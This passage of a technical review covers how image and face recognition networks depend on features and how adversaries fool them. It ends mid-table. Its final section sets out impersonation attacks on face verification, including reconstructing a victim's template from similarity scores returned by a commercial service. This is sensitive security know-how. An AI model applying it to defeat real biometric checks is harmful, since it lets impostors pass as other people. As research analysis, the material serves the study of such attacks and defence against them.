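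The same approach did less well with backgrounds. On a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land, CLIP was right only 22.4% of the time for its worst group. Suppressing background features raised this to at most 24.6%, unless the researchers accepted losses of up to four points in other groups, in which case it reached 36.6%. Either the network's evidence about the background is spread over many features, or the autoencoder did not isolate it well.

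### When one feature decides a class, and when it doesn't

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, measures how much a class depends on its strongest feature. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the last signals before the class scores. For each class, it picks the feature that is most active on average and weakens it by permanently reducing the weights of the decision layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

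Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects internal unit j to class i, cⱼ is how strongly the feature involves that unit, and α is the strength of the edit. The critical suppression threshold, α_crit, is the edit strength at which the class's score, excluding its constant term, falls to zero. A low threshold means the class depends heavily on the feature.

Suppose three units contribute 6, 3 and −4 to the score for "church", for a total of 5. If the feature uses the first two units with strength 0.5 and doesn't use the third, increasing α by 1 lowers the score by 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3, or 4.5. The threshold is therefore 5 / 4.5, or about 1.1. If the feature used the first two units with strength 0.2 instead, the threshold would be about 2.8.

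Flovik tested this on a ResNet-18 with ten easily distinguished classes. Suppressing the strongest "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. One photograph contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the label to "golf ball".

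A network can depend on a feature to recognise one class but not another class that also activates it. Churches and some old, column-shaped petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches almost unchanged, probably because the network also recognises churches by features such as steeples and stained glass.

These results may overstate how much depends on a single feature, because the edit also weakens signals from other features that pass through the same units. And since the edit changes the network's weights, it can't show that an attacker could produce the same effect by changing the picture. Flovik suggests that a low threshold may indicate vulnerability to adversarial examples, but leaves that link for future work.

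Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, got the opposite result with classes that look more alike. The classifier was a ConvNeXt network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that corresponded roughly to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows, and tested each one on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

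Setting any one of these features to zero throughout the picture never changed the predicted class and lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Blurring the matching region of the picture lowered that score by 4.503 and changed the class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a randomly chosen region. The blurred region covered up to nine of the picture's 49 patches and contained much more than the one feature.

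Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and places. The autoencoder may also have split one property among several of its 8,192 features, so that removing one left the others intact. The study covers one network and eight hand-picked features, but it shows why a region of a picture can be important without any single feature inside the network being decisive.

### Concentrated and spread weights

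A linear classifier can show the expected effect of relying on few features, all else being equal. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, and the predicted class is correct as long as the score is positive. Suppose the score is 1 and the squares of the weights add up to 1.

Now compare two kinds of attack. A visible edit may change a single feature by 2, for example from +1 to −1. A faint attack changes every feature by the same small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score. Their effects are

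fall in score from one visible edit = 2|wⱼ|

fall in score from the faint attack = ε × Σ|wⱼ|

With all the weight on one feature, a single visible edit lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1, and changes the class. A faint attack would need an ε of 1 to reach the boundary between the classes, which is too large to be faint. With a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features, a visible edit lowers the score by only 0.2, so it takes five to reach the boundary. But the weights now add up to 10, so a faint attack needs an ε of only 0.1.

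If n features share the weight equally, each has a weight of 1/√n. The table shows the smallest attacks that bring the score to zero or below.

| Features sharing the weight | Weight on each | Visible edits needed | Size of faint attack needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 |

The classifier is vulnerable to visible edits when its weights are concentrated and to faint edits when they are spread out. Neither arrangement is safer overall, because the straight-line distance to the boundary is 1 in every row.

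The table assumes that the score stays at 1 as the number of features grows. With 100 features, this requires them to be weak, with an average value of 0.1. If all 100 had a value of 1, like the single feature in the first row, the score would be 10, and reaching the boundary would take 50 visible edits or a faint attack of size 1. Spreading the weight over strong features therefore makes the classifier harder to fool with visible edits without making it easier to fool with faint ones. The trade-off in the table arises only when the additional features are weak.

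### Do real networks show the trade-off?

Training a linear classifier to resist faint changes favours a small sum of absolute weights, and therefore fewer features. If deep networks behave the same way, training them to resist faint changes should make them more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers a rough test by comparing CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways.

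| What the network learned to resist | Networks tested | Pixels changed | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Faint changes, limited per pixel | 5 | 20 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| Faint changes, limited in total size | 4 | 20 | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 2 | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |

Training against few-pixel attacks protected networks from those attacks much better than training against faint changes, which helped little. The two weaknesses are therefore at least partly separate, which fits the linear example. But training against faint changes did not make few-pixel attacks easier. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels reduced the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 to 3.3% and that of two ResNet-50s trained against faint changes to 6.7% and 7.7%. One possible reason is that such training also makes a network discard faint features,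 as it did in Elimadi's toy network, rather than only moving a fixed amount of weight from many features to a few.

Real networks also don't respond to large changes as a linear classifier would. In a linear classifier, the gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist faint changes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the prediction was almost useless. However, the combined effect of changing one pixel and restoring another was close to the sum of the two separate effects, as it would be in a linear classifier, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

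None of these experiments measured how many features the networks relied on. A network that resists few-pixel attacks may rely on more features, or it may have learned to ignore isolated pixels of extreme colour.

### Simpler and more complex versions of CLIP

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied simplicity directly and measured what happened under attack. They treat a network as simpler if it responds more to broad, gradual changes in a picture than to fine detail. To measure this, they gradually mixed one picture's low-frequency or high-frequency components into another picture and recorded how much the class scores moved. The simplicity ratio is

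ratio = sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

The researchers adjusted three CLIP models, then trained them further on CIFAR-10. They made the activation function smoother in two ResNets, which raised the ratio, and rescaled the signals between layers in a vision transformer. They attacked the models with PGD, a white-box method that takes many small gradient steps, and limited the change in each pixel to about 8 of 255 intensity levels. They also used Pixle, which rearranges pixels and needs only the network's scores.

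| Model | Version | Simplicity ratio | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Pixle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Most complex | 1.59 | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Simplest | 2.39 | 26.6% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Most complex | 0.57 | 33.9% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Simplest | 0.85 | 22.7% | 12.2% |
| Vision transformer | Most complex | 2.64 | 32.5% | 90.6% |
| Vision transformer | Simplest | 3.31 | 17.3% | 90.6% |

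The more complex version of each model resisted PGD better, and most of the other gradient-based attacks gave similar results. This fits the view that simplicity bias makes networks easier to attack. However, a smoother activation function may give gradient-based attacks a clearer signal, which would exaggerate the weakness of the simpler ResNets. Pixle avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients. Against Pixle, the simplest ResNet-50 did much worse than the original, ResNet-101 showed no steady trend across the settings in between, and the vision transformer hardly changed.

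The study also doesn't test the trade-off between concentrated and spread weights, because its measure of simplicity is not a count of features. By that measure, a network that recognised objects by a hundred broad shapes would be simpler than one that used a single fine texture, even though its weights would be spread over more features.

Chang and colleagues say in their introduction that simpler models resist transferred attacks better, but their experiment tested how well attacks made on simpler models transfer to an original model. They made the alterations on versions of either ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 that differed in simplicity, and tested them on the original version of the other network. The accuracy of ResNet-101 was 53.5% on PGD alterations from the simplest ResNet-50 and 55.3% on those from the original ResNet-50. For ResNet-50, tested on alterations from ResNet-101, the corresponding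 accuracies were 52.8% and 53.9%.

Attacks prepared on simpler models therefore worked slightly better against another model. These results don't show whether simpler models also withstand such attacks better, because the model under attack was always the same. Simple features may transfer more easily because different networks tend to learn the same ones, but a difference of one or two points is weak evidence for that.

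### What happens when reliance changes

The most direct way to test the causal claim is to change what a network relies on and then repeat the same edit. Yunis did this in an experiment with joined digits and photographs, by preventing the network from reusing its earlier directions. Swapping the digit then caused far fewer errors, so reliance on the digit had made that edit effective. But swapping the photograph, which had been harmless before, now caused errors on most of the pictures, so the weakness had moved from the digit to the photograph.

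Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads in CLIP that read words, and written words then had much less effect on the output. This supports the same conclusion for an ordinary network, that edits to a feature work because the network relies on that feature.

The broader claim, that networks are easy to fool because they rely on only a few features, has weaker support. A classifier that relies on many weak features can be just as easy to fool in another way, and none of the experiments on ordinary photographs varied the number of features while holding their strength constant. The experiments also used different networks, kinds of edit and measures of success, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the number of features.

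The sparse decision layers of Wong and colleagues would allow a closer comparison, because their sparse and ordinary networks share the same earlier layers and differ in how many features each class uses. If the number of features is what matters, visible edits to the most heavily weighted features should change the sparse network's output more often than the ordinary network's. Faint noise should change the sparse network's output less often, provided that the features this network leaves out are mostly faint.

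## Which facial features networks use to tell people apart

Face systems compare embeddings instead of assigning class labels, so an edit's effect is measured by how far it moves the embedding. If identity depends on a few facial features, changing those features should move a face's embedding about as far as replacing the whole person would, and changing other features should move it much less. Psychologists first ran this experiment on people and later repeated it on networks. In both cases, replacing about five features had the predicted effect. But networks also respond to the spacing of features, and they spread information about identity over the whole embedding.

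### Finding the features that people use

*Reverse engineering the face space* (Abudarham and Yovel, 2016) described faces by 20 features, such as lip thickness, nose size and the distance between the eyes. Volunteers rated these features in photographs of 100 white men, which turned each face into a list of 20 numbers.

Abudarham and Yovel reasoned that a feature can help people tell faces apart only if people can judge it reliably, so they measured how closely raters agreed on each feature. The typical correlation between two raters was 0.80 for lip thickness, 0.77 for hair colour and 0.75 for eye colour, but only 0.37 for eye distance and 0.34 for mouth size.

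They then edited 15 of the faces by copying in features from other men in the collection. One version replaced five features that people judge well: lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Another replaced five that people judge poorly: mouth size, eye distance, face proportion, skin colour and nose size. Forty-eight participants compared each edited face with a separate photograph of the original man and rated, from 1 to 6, how sure they were that the two were different people. The result is a score for how far the edit changed the man's apparent identity:

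perceptual distance = (edited − same) / (different − same)

Here "edited" is the average rating for the edited face, "same" the rating for two real photographs of that man, and "different" the rating for photographs of two different men. For example, if these ratings are 3.65, 2 and 5.5, the score is (3.65 − 2) / (5.5 − 2), or 0.47. A score of 0 means the edit made no difference, and a score of 1 means the man looked like someone else.

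| Features replaced | Total change in the 20 ratings | Perceptual distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five judged well, with values as different as possible | 24.1 | 1.03 |
| Five judged well, from randomly chosen men | 16.3 | 0.92 |
| Five judged poorly, with values as different as possible | 20.8 | 0.47 |

The random replacements changed the ratings less than the edits in the last row did, but changed the apparent identity about twice as much. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the size of the changes. The poorly judged features still mattered, since a score of 0.47 is almost halfway to a different person. The count of five is slightly too low for the other group, because copying a man's hair sometimes also changed its length and the height of the forehead.

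Later work with famous faces gave a clearer result. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel report that people recognised none of the celebrities tested once four or five of the well-judged features, which they call critical features, had changed. George Clooney was still recognisable after changes to five non-critical features. The critical features are decisive as a group, but because the experiments changed them together, we can't tell whether any one of them is decisive alone.

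Critical features may be useful because they change little with viewpoint. When Abudarham and Yovel showed one of two faces turned to the side, agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportion and the nose, and little or not at all for most of the critical features. Which features are critical probably depends on whose faces people are comparing. Hair colour, for example, varies much less among Asian or African faces than among white ones.

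### The same edits in a face network

To find out whether networks depend on the same features, Abudarham and colleagues used 25 faces and compared a reference photograph of each man with four others:

- another photograph of the same man
- that second photograph with non-critical features replaced
- that second photograph with critical features replaced
- a photograph of a different man

An Inception v3 network trained on 300 photographs each of 1,000 people scored 96.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. The same network design trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet scored 69.8%. People score about 97.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

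In the face-trained network, editing critical features moved the embedding further than editing non-critical ones. The difference was significantly smaller in the object-trained network, where the distances were fairly similar for all four kinds of pair.

The amount of visible change can't explain why critical edits had more effect. Because hair covers a large area, Abudarham and colleagues measured the distances between the photographs pixel by pixel, and found that critical and non-critical edits were equally far from the reference photograph.

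The two networks represented faces similarly in their early layers and diverged only in the last three to five of the 17 layers examined. When Abudarham and colleagues retrained only the final stage of the object-trained network on faces, its accuracy on the standard test rose to 83.3%. Retraining the last two stages raised accuracy to 95.7% and made the network respond to the edits almost exactly as the face-trained one did. The features a network learns from objects are therefore nearly good enough for faces, and the sensitivity to critical facial features comes from how the last layers combine those learned features.

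Abudarham and colleagues claim only that the information the network uses is correlated with lip thickness and eye shape, not that the network measures them. For instance, it might respond to the contrast around the mouth, which also changes when someone edits the lips. They measured average distances and set no decision threshold, so the experiment does not show how many edited faces a working system would have rejected.

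### What training data produces this sensitivity

In *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025) investigated how much experience with faces a network needs. They trained VGG-16 on 64 sets of photographs, one for each combination of eight numbers of people (from 2 to 1,000) and eight numbers of photographs per person (from 1 to 300).

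No network trained on fewer than ten people, or on fewer than five photographs of each, scored above 75% on the standard face test, however large the other number was. In networks trained on small sets, the distances between faces resembled pixel distances, and critical features had no special role. With larger sets, the distances became more like those in a network trained on more than 8,000 people, where replacing a face's critical features moved it about as far as replacing it with another person's face.

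Across the 64 networks, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 30% for sensitivity to non-critical features. For how well a network recognised a person from a different angle, the figures were 86% and 21%. These are correlations, and more data could improve accuracy and sensitivity separately. But a plausible reason for them to rise together is that a network learns from several photographs of one person to disregard whatever changes with pose or lighting, and from photographs of many people to disregard whatever they have in common.

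More data strengthened the networks' reliance on these features, whereas Marty and colleagues found that more data could make a network abandon a crude colour cue. The facial features therefore look less like shortcuts than the cues in the experiments on simplicity bias do. However, the 64 networks learned only from white faces, because the test faces were white.

### Moving features instead of replacing them

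Eye distance is a non-critical feature, but networks do respond to it. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited photographs of 48 women in two ways. They changed the configuration, or spacing of the features, by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. They also replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's.

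Each edit came in two versions, such as eyes close together and eyes far apart, or mouths from two different donors. The researchers compared the embeddings of the two versions using 1 minus their cosine similarity. In two networks of very different design, moving features changed the embedding more than replacing them did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect. The same pairs tended to differ most in both networks, with a correlation of 0.92.

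Part of this difference was already in the pictures, because moving a feature changed the pixels more than replacing it did. Strehle and colleagues therefore compared the embeddings with the pixels and found that moving features produced a larger difference in the embeddings than in the pixels, while replacing them produced about the same difference in both. They conclude that the networks amplify information about spacing. The comparison is rough, because a given cosine similarity may not mean the same thing for pixels as for embeddings.

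The result does not directly contradict the work on critical features. Strehle and colleagues replaced one part of the face at a time and left the hair alone, whereas Abudarham and Yovel replaced five features at once and usually chose the most different values they could find. Strehle and colleagues also moved features until the change was just noticeable, with no fixed measure of size, so their changes in spacing can't be matched in size to changes in the lips. But their experiment shows that networks use something that a short list of replaceable parts leaves out.

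Other evidence also suggests that the list is incomplete. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023) found that a network did better than people on a face-matching task that included identical twins. These twins usually have the same eye colour, eye shape and lips, so the network probably used finer differences as well.

### Masking one region at a time

Researchers can also test how much a network relies on each part of a face by hiding that part. In *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-101 to recognise 512 people and repeated the experiment on three sets of photographs. Average accuracy was 86.5% on whole faces. Masking the eyebrows lowered it by 43.0 percentage points, the eyes by 30.1, the mouth by 20.3 and the nose by 14.5. Masks of the same size in random places lowered it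 by only 6.0 points. The eyebrow mask had the largest effect even though it was half the size of the others.

The eyebrows' first place is somewhat uncertain, because blurring them did less harm than blurring any other region. The large loss appeared only when a black bar covered them completely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network needs to locate the eyebrows but doesn't need their details. The bar may also have disturbed features that the network computes from the eyes just below.

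They then masked two regions at once and compared the loss with the sum of the two separate losses.

| Regions masked | Fall in accuracy (points) | Sum of the separate falls (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyebrows and mouth | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| Eyes and mouth | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| Eyes and nose | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Mouth and nose | 34.3 | 34.8 |

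In four of the six rows, the joint loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses, though only barely in one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of holistic processing, in which the network treats the face as a whole. A simpler explanation is that either region can make up for the loss of the other, like the toy zebra's stripes and mane, which can happen even when the score is a plain sum of separate features. The eyebrows and eyes are the clear exception, because masking the eyebrows caused many of the same errors as masking the eyes.

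With all four regions masked, accuracy fell to about 9%. Random guessing among 512 people would give 0.2%, so the rest of the picture still contained some information about identity.

### Large changes that leave the match intact

Networks can also tolerate changes that people find striking. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial face recognition systems in 2019. They calculated the difference between average male and female faces and added it to photographs of real people to make men look like women and vice versa. They used the same method to make white faces look Black. Each system then compared the altered face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person, using its maker's recommended threshold.

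| Alteration | Pairs accepted as the same person, lowest to highest system |
| --- | --- |
| Man made to look like a woman | 42.9% to 100% |
| Woman made to look like a man | 30.3% to 99.2% |
| Man made to look Black | 0.5% to 76.4% |
| Woman made to look Black | 0% to 44.7% |

Hancock and colleagues argue from earlier research that people would immediately reject such pairs. Four of the six systems, however, accepted more than 90% of the pairs in each direction, male to female and female to male. Some of the alterations were incomplete, and software still classified 41 of the 170 altered men as male.

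The systems that were best at ordinary face matching also accepted altered faces most often. Better networks may be less affected by variation in appearance. The thresholds may also partly explain the result, since a lenient system accepts more pairs of every kind. In either case, a network may still match an edited face to the original when a human observer would see a different person. People and networks agree about critical features, but they do not respond alike to every visible change.

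### How identity is spread over the embedding

Critical features are properties of a face, but the numbers in an embedding are not labeled with such properties. If only a few of those numbers carried information about identity, removing them would make recognition fail. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* by keeping random subsets of a network's 512 final units, each of which supplies one number of the embedding. They used photographs of 3,531 people and drew 50 subsets of each size.

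Accuracy here is the chance that two photographs of one person score higher than two photographs of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was almost 1.0 with the full embedding, about 0.95 with any 16 of its units, about 0.80 with any four, and about 0.72 with any two.

This result shows that a few features are enough for fairly good recognition, not that they decide identity. A random 16 units are enough, but so are the other 496, so neither group is necessary. The embedding therefore differs greatly from the sparse decision layers of Wong and colleagues, which do depend on a few features. A score of 0.95 is also an average over all thresholds, so results may still be poor at strict ones.

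Parde and colleagues found that small subsets of units work because each unit contributes something different, not because they all repeat the same information. Differences between people explained 69% of the variation in a typical unit, yet the units were nearly uncorrelated with one another. Each unit mixed information about identity, sex and viewpoint, so none stood for a recognisable property. An edit to the eyebrows would therefore probably change many of the 512 numbers a little rather than one a lot.

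Sex explained less than half a percent of the variation in a typical unit, although all the units together could classify it with 91.1% accuracy. If the commercial systems store faces in a similar way, this may help explain why they so often still matched a person whose apparent sex had been changed.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, seem to have found the opposite. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to VGG-16 and looked for units whose activity differed between people. In every layer, only these identity-selective units could tell people apart. The same was true for 50 other people and for cartoon versions of the original faces.

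The two findings are compatible. Parde and colleagues studied only the last layer, where every unit passed a similar test, while Wang and colleagues included early layers, where many units have other uses. Parde and colleagues also used over 22,000 photographs, enough to detect weaker differences. Units that fail a test for distinguishing people will naturally be poor at it.

Wang and colleagues switched off random units in every convolutional layer of VGG-16. Recognition got only slightly worse with 10% of the units off, got clearly worse in the later layers with 30% to 50% off, and failed completely with 70% or more off. Switching off 30% of the units in just one layer usually had little effect, so the network did not depend on a few units.

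### Losing one identity and taking on another

The edits to critical features stop a system from recognising a face, which is evasion. They do not show that the system would accept the face as a specific other person, which is impersonation. A small calculation shows how much harder impersonation is.

Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and an edit lowers a face's similarity to its own template from 1 to 0.3. The embedding has then moved in some direction u, at right angles to the template. If another person's template v originally had a similarity of 0 to the face, its similarity after the edit is

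√(1 − 0.3²) × (u · v) = 0.95 × (u · v)

Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√512, or 0.04, so the edited face is still almost unrelated to the other person. To reach a threshold of 0.6, u · v would have to be at least 0.63, so the edit must point strongly towards that one person. Impersonation attacks on face systems search for such a direction.

A simple way to make one person's face more like another's is to copy over part of the other face. Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (*What makes you, you?*, 2022) swapped the eyes, nose, mouth or whole face between photographs of 50 people and blended the edges. As a control, they first swapped parts between photographs of the same person. This lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the editing itself had little effect.

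For swaps between different people, the researchers used a network that classifies a face as one of 2,622 people. They also compared embeddings from three other networks with a gallery of 50 photographs, each of a different person, and took the closest match.

| Part copied from the donor | Classified as the original person | Classified as the donor | Donor closest in the gallery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
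| None | 96.2% | – | – |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 32.9% | 1.1% | 12.2% to 26.8% |
| Nose | 91.6% | 0% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Mouth | 92.5% | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Whole face | 3.7% | 37.8% | 65.8% to 86.6% |

Swapping the eye region made the classifier fail to recognize the original person about two-thirds of the time, but it identified the face as the person the eyes came from in only about one case in a hundred. Swapping the mouth had little effect, although human raters agreed most about lip thickness. A critical feature may therefore matter only in combination with others.

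The gallery results show that the eyes carry some of the donor's identity, since the donor was picked more often than the 2% expected from guessing. But this test was much easier for an impostor than verification, because the donor only had to be a closer match than 49 other people and did not have to reach any threshold. Even so, the original person remained the closest match in more than 60% of cases.

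Even when the whole face was replaced, the classifier named the donor in only 51.1% of swaps between people of the same sex and 21.6% of swaps between a man and a woman. The hair and background still belonged to the original person, and Ferrari and colleagues conclude that such surroundings contribute to recognition. The three gallery networks, which were trained on more tightly cropped faces, picked the donor more often.

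The experiments on critical features did not test even this limited form of impersonation. Abudarham and Yovel usually took each replacement feature from the man who differed most on that feature, so an edited face had no single donor to resemble.

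## Impersonation of face recognition and the safeguards against it

When Ferrari and colleagues copied one person's eyes into another person's photograph, a face classifier almost never identified the result as the donor. But an impostor can succeed without copying visible parts, because any image will do if its embedding is close enough to the victim's template. Researchers have found such images both with and without access to a network's weights, and in 2026 they found some that worked at thresholds meant for high-security uses.

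### Why accuracy on ordinary faces is a weak guide

Face recognition systems now rarely confuse two people who are not trying to deceive them. NIST's continuing test of one-to-one comparison covers more than 350 algorithms and by default uses a false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the March 2026 results, Iris ID's algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at that rate, yet ranked only 112th. Searches of large galleries are also accurate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023, the best algorithm in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots matched 99.88% of faces correctly.

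These figures describe accidental resemblance. Standards documents use the term "zero-effort impostor" for someone who simply presents an unrelated face and hopes for a match. If Q such attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^Q

where FMR is the false match rate. With 30 attempts at a rate of one in 10,000, P is about 0.3%. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, measured almost the same value using random faces, 0.294% for Amazon's Rekognition service and 0.325% for an open network. At a rate of one in a million, 30 attempts would succeed only 0.003% of the time.

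The formula assumes that the impostor knows nothing about how the network arranges faces. Someone who does know can choose images that are far more likely to match than random ones.

### Imitating another person's embedding

An attacker who knows the network's weights has the easiest task. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) altered a photograph of the attacker in small steps until its embedding was close enough to the victim's template. They used VGG Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people, and averaged up to 50 photographs of each person to make the templates. The attackers were twelve celebrities, six of whom were not among the 2,622.

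The threshold accepted one in 1,000 comparisons between different people as a match. At that setting, each of the six outsiders could pass for any of the 2,622 people, and most of the alterations were too faint to notice. When Rozsa and colleagues used the same network as an ordinary classifier, the attacks succeeded about 98% of the time and needed slightly more visible changes. They concluded that systems that compare embeddings are easier to fool than classifiers. Cosine similarity made recognition more accurate than the other distance measure they tried, but also made the system easier to attack.

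Part of the difference probably comes from the decision rule. To fool the classifier, the altered face had to score higher for the victim than for any of 2,621 other people. In verification, it only had to exceed one threshold, and a false match rate of one in 1,000 is lenient by current standards.

Also in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried a physical version of the attack with printed eyeglass frames. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, describe how a network misclassified attackers who wore these glasses. A pattern designed to fool a network can disturb many of its internal features at once, as a few altered pixels can. The attack's success with frames that cover only a small part of the face therefore does not by itself show that networks rely on a few facial features.

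Li and colleagues also measured how often a white-box attacker can succeed without visible changes. They attacked VGG Face as a classifier and limited the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes above about 2 were easy to see. With a limit of 1.5, attackers could impersonate only 10.4% of randomly chosen victims. The figure rose to 25.7% when both attacker and victim were young white men. These rates are much lower than those Rozsa and colleagues reported, who measured how visible their alterations were but set no strict limit.

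Changes in pose and lighting made the attack harder still. With a limit of 2, an alteration calculated for one photograph of the attacker worked 39.9% of the time. When the same alteration had to work on two photographs, success fell to 2.3%, and with three it fell to 0.6%. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to wear the alteration, because the pattern on a pair of glasses stays the same when the wearer turns their head.

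### Locating a template from similarity scores

Some commercial systems keep their weights private but still return a similarity score. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, showed that these scores can be enough for an attacker to impersonate someone. The attacker doesn't know the network's design, its weights or what the victim looks like, but can submit images and receive a score for how closely each one matches the victim's enrolled face.

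The attack works because two people whose embeddings are close together in one face network tend to be close together in another, even if the networks differ in design and training data. The target system's score for a submitted image therefore shows roughly how far the victim's template would be from that image in the attacker's own network. A single score fits many possible positions, so the attacker combines scores from many images to narrow them down, much as distances from several landmarks narrow down a position on a map. Another network then generates a face for the estimated position.

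Kim and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on Amazon Rekognition, which scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100. Its default threshold for a match is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. The attacker made 100 comparisons with each victim's enrolled face and then submitted one generated face. The table shows how often that face passed on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard collection of web photographs.

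| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier method, repeated by Kim and colleagues | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With a correction for differences between the networks | 70.9% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| With better-chosen directions | 99.6% | 97.4% | 46.7% |
| With both | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With both and a more accurate face generator | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

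The earlier method succeeded about a fifth of the time at the default threshold, but almost never at a threshold of 99. Choosing better directions in the embedding made the biggest single difference. On two harder collections, with photographs in different poses or from different ages, the full attack succeeded 95.2% and 96.9% of the time at a threshold of 99.

The 100 queries include only comparisons with the victim's template. The attacker must first use the same service to compare many generated faces with one another. This step doesn't involve the victim, and the attacker can reuse its results.

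The attack's success rate on web photographs ranged from 32.6% to 89.3% against three open networks, at an estimated false match rate of one in a million. The lowest figure was for a vision transformer that differed from the attacker's own network in design, training method and training data. The table compares the attack with genuine pairs (two real photographs of the same person).

| Target network | Photographs | Genuine pairs accepted | Generated faces accepted |
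| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer | Web photographs | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| Vision transformer | Different poses | 53.1% | 37.2% |
| Vision transformer | Different ages | 32.0% | 50.3% |
| TopoFR (convolutional) | Web photographs | 97.2% | 89.3% |
| TopoFR (convolutional) | Different poses | 60.1% | 93.1% |
| TopoFR (convolutional) | Different ages | 58.6% | 93.5% |

In three of the six rows, the system accepted the generated face more often than another photograph of the real person. The generated face imitates the stored template directly, whereas a new photograph may show the person years older or facing another way. Raising the threshold further would therefore reject many real users before it stopped the impostor.

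The similarity threshold for these tests is uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated it from samples of 4,096 people, which give about 8.4 million pairs. The threshold for a false-match rate of one in a million therefore depends on the eight or so most similar pairs, and a few mislabelled photographs could raise it. For the vision transformer, the threshold rises from 0.30 at a rate of one in 100,000 to 0.52 at one in a million. At the lower threshold, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on web photographs. If mislabelled photographs did raise the stricter threshold, the figures in the table understate how well the attack works.

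### How 100 directions can be enough

The embeddings in this attack have 512 numbers, but the attacker learns about the victim in only 100 directions. That can be enough. In the earlier example, the user's template was (2, 1, 2). Suppose an attacker knows only the first two numbers and puts zero for the third. The similarity between (2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) is 5 / (3 × √5), or about 0.75, which clears the example's threshold of 0.6.

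In general, if a template y has length 1 and p is the part of it that lies along the known directions, then

cos(y, p) = ‖p‖

so the similarity equals the length of the known part. A threshold of 0.54 requires a length of 0.54, which is only 29% of the template's squared length. The attacker can get everything else wrong by leaving it out.

Knowing 100 random directions out of 512 would typically give a similarity of √(100/512), or 0.44, which is too low to pass. But faces don't spread evenly over the embedding. Kim and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The top 100 directions gave an average similarity of 0.64, and more than 97% of the faces passed.

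That result assumes ideal conditions, in which the attacker knows the target network and can produce a face with exactly the desired embedding. Kim and colleagues brought the earlier attack closer to these conditions one step at a time to find out where it lost accuracy.

| Conditions | Average similarity to the victim |
| --- | --- |
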